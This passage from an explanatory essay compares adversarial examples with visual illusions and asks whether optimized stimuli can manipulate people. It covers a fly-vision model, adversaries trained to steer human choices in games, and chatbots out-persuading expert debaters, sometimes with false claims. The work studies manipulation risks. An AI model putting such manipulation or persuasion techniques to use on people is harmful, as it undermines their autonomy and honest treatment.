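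Yakubovskaya and colleagues measured a transformation in IT and could produce the shift by applying it to a network's features. This shows that the features can represent a shifted position. It does little to explain why the shift occurs, because a transformation taken from neurons that already show the shift will tend to reproduce it.

The human result matters most for the comparison with perturbations. It is an exception to the claim that illusions depend on very particular images, because seeing the same stripes for a few seconds shifted people's reports for 40 varied pictures, none of which had been altered. But the effect came from what people had seen beforehand, and they misjudged an object's position rather than its identity.

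### One computation behind an illusion and an attack

The strongest evidence for a link comes from a model of a fly's visual system. In *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied FlyNet, a version of the flyvis model that Dhawan attacked. In their task, a computer-generated object flies either straight at the model's eye or past it. A small network uses the activity of the model's T4 and T5 cells, which detect moving edges, to classify the object's path as a hit or a miss.

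The researchers began with reverse-phi, an illusion in which a moving pattern swaps its light and dark areas between frames and appears to move backwards. People, macaques and flies all see the reversed motion, and flies turn the wrong way in response. The researchers made the approaching object swap its contrast every third of a second. At each swap, the model's probability of a hit dropped sharply and then recovered, and estimates of the object's position and velocity, read from the same cells, became inaccurate.

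Next, a program searched for a texture that would lower the estimated probability of a hit for an object on a collision course, with a penalty for moving far from the starting texture. Unlike the reverse-phi object, this one kept the same texture throughout its approach. The new texture lowered the estimated probability of a hit and also made the position and velocity estimates worse.

The researchers then tested whether the model had failed only because the texture was unfamiliar. Starting from the misleading texture, the program searched for the nearest one that restored the correct answer. This new texture was just as far from the training textures, yet the model handled it well. At least in this model, an unfamiliar input isn't enough to cause the failure, which is evidence against the general form of Wiyatno and colleagues' explanation.

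What the misleading texture and reverse-phi have in common is their effect on a simple measure of motion. Let $C_i$ and $C_j$ be the brightness at two neighbouring points of the model's eye, measured relative to the average, with $i$ nearer the centre of the expanding object and $j$ further out. The Hassenstein–Reichardt correlation, a standard account of how insects detect motion, compares each point with its neighbour a short time $\tau$ later:

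$$g(\tau)=\big\langle C_i(t-\tau)\,C_j(t)-C_j(t-\tau)\,C_i(t)\big\rangle$$

The brackets mean an average over time and over all such pairs. Suppose a light patch moves outwards, from the inner point ($C_i=+1$) to the outer point 80 milliseconds later ($C_j=+1$). The first product is then +1. The other point is empty at both times, so the second product is zero and $g$ is positive, which indicates an approaching object. If the patch turns dark on the way, $C_j$ is −1 and $g$ becomes negative, which indicates a shrinking object.

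A fixed texture can presumably produce the same result through the spacing of its light and dark patches, which sweep outwards as the object grows. If a dark patch reaches the outer point 80 milliseconds after a light one was at the inner point, the product is negative even though everything is moving outwards.

When the texture misled the model most, $g$ was close to its value under reverse-phi. The activity of the 5,768 T4 and T5 cells was also closer to the reverse-phi pattern than with the original or restored texture. To test the cause directly, the researchers had a program with no access to the model find a texture that made $g$ as low as possible. The probability of a hit fell to about 0.3 with this texture, whereas a texture that made $g$ as high as possible kept the probability above 0.8.

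This is much better evidence than a shared wrong answer, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the failure followed. It doesn't show that the correlation explains the whole attack, since a texture that lowers $g$ may also change other things. Garcia-Duran and colleagues believe they are the first to link an illusion to an adversarial stimulus in one system through a computation that both exploit.

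### From a model of a fly to a person

The result undermines the idea that illusions and adversarial examples must work differently. A program given no information about illusions found a weakness that vision scientists had already discovered through one. The misleading texture also fits the sceptic's description of illusions, because it exploits an assumption that usually holds. Under natural conditions, neighbouring points that brighten one after the other usually do indicate motion.

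This may extend to people, because they see reverse-phi and, as Garcia-Duran and colleagues point out, mammals share the correlation-based way of detecting motion. Bach and Atala-Gérard's proposed model of the rotating snakes also uses an array of correlation-type detectors, followed by a step in which strong responses level off. It predicts the weak backward rotation that observers see at certain shades of grey. A texture designed to reverse these correlations might therefore make people misjudge how an approaching object moves.

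But nobody has shown the texture to a fly or a person. In FlyNet, an ordinary network trained by the researchers replaces the later neurons that detect approaching objects and trigger a fly's escape. The results come from one model, which the researchers assembled by editing the weights of two trained ones. Dhawan's tests are a reason for caution, because most trained versions of flyvis failed to reproduce another motion illusion that real flies have. A person watching a ball approach can also use its growing outline and the difference between the two eyes' views, so a false signal from one kind of motion detector may not change their judgement.

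The study also did not test invisible changes. The program was penalized for altering the texture, but the result did not have to look like the original. The error was in estimating motion, the kind of property that illusions have always affected. In object recognition, nobody has found a comparable statistic that a program could reverse on its own to make people name the wrong object.

Experiments on real animals would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could show flies the original, misleading and restored textures on a looming object and count how often they jump. If the misleading texture made flies jump less often and the restored one didn't, the model would have predicted a new illusion for flies. People could watch the same three objects and judge whether each would hit them, first with one eye covered and then with both open. This would test whether the weakness exists in human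 vision and whether depth information from the second eye corrects it.

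## How far the results extend to choices and beliefs

The experiments so far concern what people see, or what they say a picture resembles. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote both Google studies of transfer to people, thinks the results should also make people worry about manipulation. In his 2023 talk he called the targeted manipulation of people one of his largest medium-term fears about AI. He sometimes scrolls through Twitter for two hours without meaning to, even though Twitter only rearranges existing posts. He thinks he "wouldn't stand a chance" against a program that used his online history to generate video, sound and text for his particular brain.

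He tentatively cites adversarial examples as a reason to take this fear seriously. They show that someone can control an artificial neural system very precisely, and the experiments show that some of the effect carries over to people. He concludes that people should worry more about "manipulative superstimuli".

Getting from a perturbed omelette to such a stimulus requires three things. Perturbations must bias people's choices, the bias must grow when the attacker knows more about the person, and it must extend to what the person wants or believes. There is good evidence that perturbations bias choices, though at the smallest perturbation limit the bias was only about two percentage points in a forced choice.

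### Knowing more about the viewer

*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* has the most direct evidence that data on a person helps steer what that person sees. Eighteen people each named about 500 ambiguous, computer-generated digits, and the researchers tuned a network to each person's answers. They then paired participants and generated about 180 new images per pair, each meant to look like one digit to one person, such as a 3, and a different digit to the other, such as a 7.

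The two people chose different digits from the intended pair 3 percentage points more often on these images than on the earlier ones, which the researchers hadn't made for specific people. When they split this way, each person chose the digit intended for them 12 points more often. The second increase is better evidence for tailoring, because a better general model of how people read digits could produce more disagreement but couldn't predict which person would choose which digit.

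Personal data helped modestly, with visibly ambiguous images. Nobody has shown that it makes a faint perturbation of a clear photograph more effective. The scanner experiments of Gu and colleagues are not encouraging either, because pictures fitted to one person's brain activated the targeted face region no more strongly than pictures fitted to a group.

No experiment has tested whether a perturbation can change what people want or believe. Someone who picks one picture of an omelette as slightly more cat-like hasn't come to want a cat or to believe that the picture shows one. The evidence that computed inputs can change choices and opinions comes from experiments in which people could see or read everything that influenced them.

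### Steering a run of choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, looked for weaknesses in how people learn and choose. They collected the choices of several hundred people in a simple game and trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of past events, to predict each next choice. A second program, the adversary, then played the game against this network many thousands of times and learned which events pushed the choices towards a goal. Finally, the adversary played against new people recruited online.

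In the first game, people repeatedly chose between a left and a right square. A smiling face meant they had won a cent, and a sad face meant they hadn't. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square would pay. Its goal was to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it couldn't make the target pay more often.

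The adversary worked around this limit by controlling when people saw the rewards. It usually began by rewarding the target until the person had settled on it. It then assigned the other square's rewards to moments when the person was unlikely to choose that square, so these rewards counted towards the 25 but the person never saw them. If the person switched away from the target, the adversary rewarded the target more often for a while. Some simulated players tended to return to the target right after trying the other square and getting no reward, so the adversary put a reward on the other square at that point.

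In one of the other two games, people had to press a key when they saw a common "go" shape and hold back when they saw a rare "no-go" shape. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. In the other, a person received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest some of them with a partner played by the adversary. The investment tripled, and the partner decided how much to return.

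| Game | People used to fit the model | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | People chose the target 70% of the time, against 50% for an even split |
| Go or no-go, 350 trials | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Investment, adversary out for profit | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned more than a partner who repaid at random |
| Investment, adversary out for fairness | 232 | 155 | The two players' earnings were closer than with a random partner |

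The profit-seeking adversary first built trust by returning up to 75% of very small investments, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The go/no-go adversary didn't react to individual people. It mostly moved the no-go shapes towards the end, when people made more mistakes. Two extra errors is a small effect, and the two groups took part at different times, but a large effect was unlikely because the adversary could change only the order of the shapes.

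This work is the closest behavioural counterpart to an adversarial perturbation. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a guide model to people, optimised an attack on the model within a budget, and then tested the attack on a different group of people. The attack changed a sequence of events instead of pixels. People clearly saw every smiling face they received, but they couldn't see the reward schedule, including the rewards on squares they had passed up.

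It is also doubtful that the people who preferred the target were making a mistake. The target had paid when they tried it, and the other square mostly hadn't. Anyone with the same evidence might reasonably have chosen the same way, much as someone who says "dog" may be right if a perturbation has drawn a dog. The experiment shows that a program can arrange misleading experiences for people, but it doesn't show that their preference lasted beyond the game, where the stakes were a few cents.

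The attacks were quite specific to the system they were built for. An adversary trained against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, made that algorithm choose the target 73% of the time, but made the model of human players choose it only 58% of the time. The adversary trained on the human model succeeded 76% of the time against that model and 55% against Q-learning. Exploiting how people learn therefore requires data on people. In this game, data on other people was enough to start with, and the adversary followed each new player's choices as the game went on.

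### Persuasion in plain view

People can also try to change beliefs through ordinary argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading chatbots with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was a person.

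The chatbots raised agreement by about 14 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. Randomly recruited people raised it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition by 8.3. The debaters had picked the topics and prepared for about eight hours each. After further coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them, they raised agreement by 9.7 points.

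The results suggest that the chatbots persuaded people by making many factual claims, rather than by exploiting some hidden weakness in their readers. A chatbot made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to the length and speed of a debater's messages, it made about 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with how far opinions moved. But the restriction also changed the length and speed of the messages, so this doesn't prove that the claims caused the effect. The researchers had told the chatbots to persuade by giving information, so nobody searched for strange wordings that might work better.

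The effect also extended to behaviour in a separate experiment, where people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to a chatbot gave about 21 pence more than a comparison group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

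Readers can examine an argument, unlike a perturbation, but this protected people less than one might hope. Participants were almost no more likely to feel that a partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of the transcripts, partly because someone could use conversations labeled with their effect on opinion to train more persuasive systems.

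These results support Sohl-Dickstein's worry about generated media better than the perturbation experiments do. The personal feed he imagines would consist of things people can see and hear, so it could be just as manipulative even if subtle perturbations had no effect on people.

### Objections to hidden triggers

A stronger worry is that some pattern of light could control a person without persuading them of anything. Commenters on an online forum debated this under a science-fiction story in which patterns in the night sky take over the minds of people who look up. One commenter thought it possible in principle, because light causes neural activity, which determines behaviour. The same commenter argued that advertising already shows people can be steered to some extent.

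The same commenter granted that perturbations which work on many AI systems, especially systems trained on different data, tend to look more reasonable to people. A sceptic argued that this counts against a hidden trigger. If one perturbation works on very different minds, its effect probably comes from something that anyone good at interpreting images would pick up, so a person could see it too.

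The evidence mostly supports the sceptic, at least for large effects. The perturbations that changed people's reports most came from adversarially trained networks and added recognisable parts of animals to the images. The evidence is less clear for small effects. Perturbations that look like noise transfer between ordinary networks and shift people's choices slightly, and Dujmović and colleagues found that fooling many similar networks doesn't make an image more meaningful to people.

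The attacker could instead exploit something peculiar to one brain. The sceptic expected such a perturbation to fail on other people, and perhaps on the same person from another angle or in another mood. Building it would require close observation of that brain, which in monkeys has meant implanted electrodes, thousands of photographs and a model of about ten recorded sites. A person's clicks are much easier to collect but provide much less information. Five hundred answers to a ten-way question contain at most about 1,700 bits, whereas the gradient for a single photograph has 150,528 slopes. The digit experiment could work with so little information because it adjusted a network that already recognised digits well.

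The sceptic also argued that vision influences behaviour mostly through a narrow summary of what a thing looks like, so a picture of something can do little that the thing itself couldn't. This is probably too strong, since perturbing a picture might affect brain areas involved in emotion and decisions without changing how it looks, although no one has observed that. As the sceptic pointed out, even if such perturbations exist, there may not be one for every action a manipulator might want.

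The other commenter offered cults as a human example. The sceptic replied that cults have much stronger means of influence, since they respond to what a member does, reward it, and control much of what the member sees and hears for months. That seems right, though the adversary in the two-squares game had a little of the same advantage because, unlike a fixed image, it could respond to what a person did.

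### Flashing images and seizures

Flashing is one well-established way for an image to disturb the brain without persuading the viewer of anything. On 16 December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* on Japanese television included a few seconds of red and blue flashes, about twelve per second. Ambulances took nearly 700 viewers to hospital, most of them children. Some had seizures, and others had headaches, nausea or blurred vision.

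Flashing light makes large numbers of neurons in the visual cortex fire at the same time. This is harmless to most people, but in people with photosensitive epilepsy the synchronised activity can grow into a seizure. Some of the children had never had a seizure before, so they had no reason to look away.

This shows that a picture can affect the brain through more than its meaning. But the flashes are a poor model for an adversarial perturbation. They filled much of the screen with bright, alternating colours that every viewer could see. They also weren't targeted in the sense used for perturbations, because nobody can use flicker to choose what a viewer sees, wants or does. An attacker can choose the victim, and people have maliciously sent flashing images to someone they knew had epilepsy, but the result is still a seizure.

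The danger from flashes is also fairly easy to screen for, because it depends on a few measurable properties, mainly their rate, brightness, colour and area. Broadcasting guidelines commonly limit flashing to about three times a second, and software can check a programme before it airs. No comparable rule exists for computed perturbations, whose effect depends on how they interact with the picture they alter.

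### Altering the view for someone's benefit

In their 2025 paper on monkeys, Gaziv and colleagues propose using visual perturbations to help people. Electrodes and light-based methods can already change the activity of chosen neurons, but they require surgery and are still imprecise. A drug can do so only if some molecule marks out the right neurons, and there may be no such molecule. Augmented-reality glasses could add a perturbation to whatever the person was looking at in real time, or a screen could show material that already contained it. The aim would be to change activity in areas connected to IT, such as the amygdala, while leaving ordinary sight and behaviour almost undisturbed.

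They call this "prospective and speculative". A screen would involve less time pressure than glasses because a program could alter a film in advance. The program would still have to allow for where the viewer looks.

The method also required surgery, because researchers fitted the model to recordings from electrode arrays implanted in the animals' brains, although delivering a perturbation requires none. To use it on a patient, researchers would need either a model that works without such recordings or a scanner far more precise than current ones.

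The main text of the paper doesn't discuss consent or misuse. The treatment would be comfortable because patients can't see the perturbation, but that also makes it hard to supervise. A patient can't tell whether the perturbation is switched on or whether it is the one the doctor described, and neither can someone who never agreed to it. Drugs have some of these problems too, but people usually know when they have swallowed a pill.

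Dezfouli and colleagues are more explicit that their method can serve either purpose. They trained the fairness-seeking partner to show that an "adversary" can also help people cooperate, and they hope the method will help people detect and avoid flawed choices. *AIs influence on human decision making*, an article from CSIRO, the Australian science agency where two of the three researchers worked, urges organisations to learn what such technologies can and can't do, and points to an ethics framework that the agency had helped the government release. This advice is about AI in general and doesn't address who should be allowed to run such a program on people who don't know about it.
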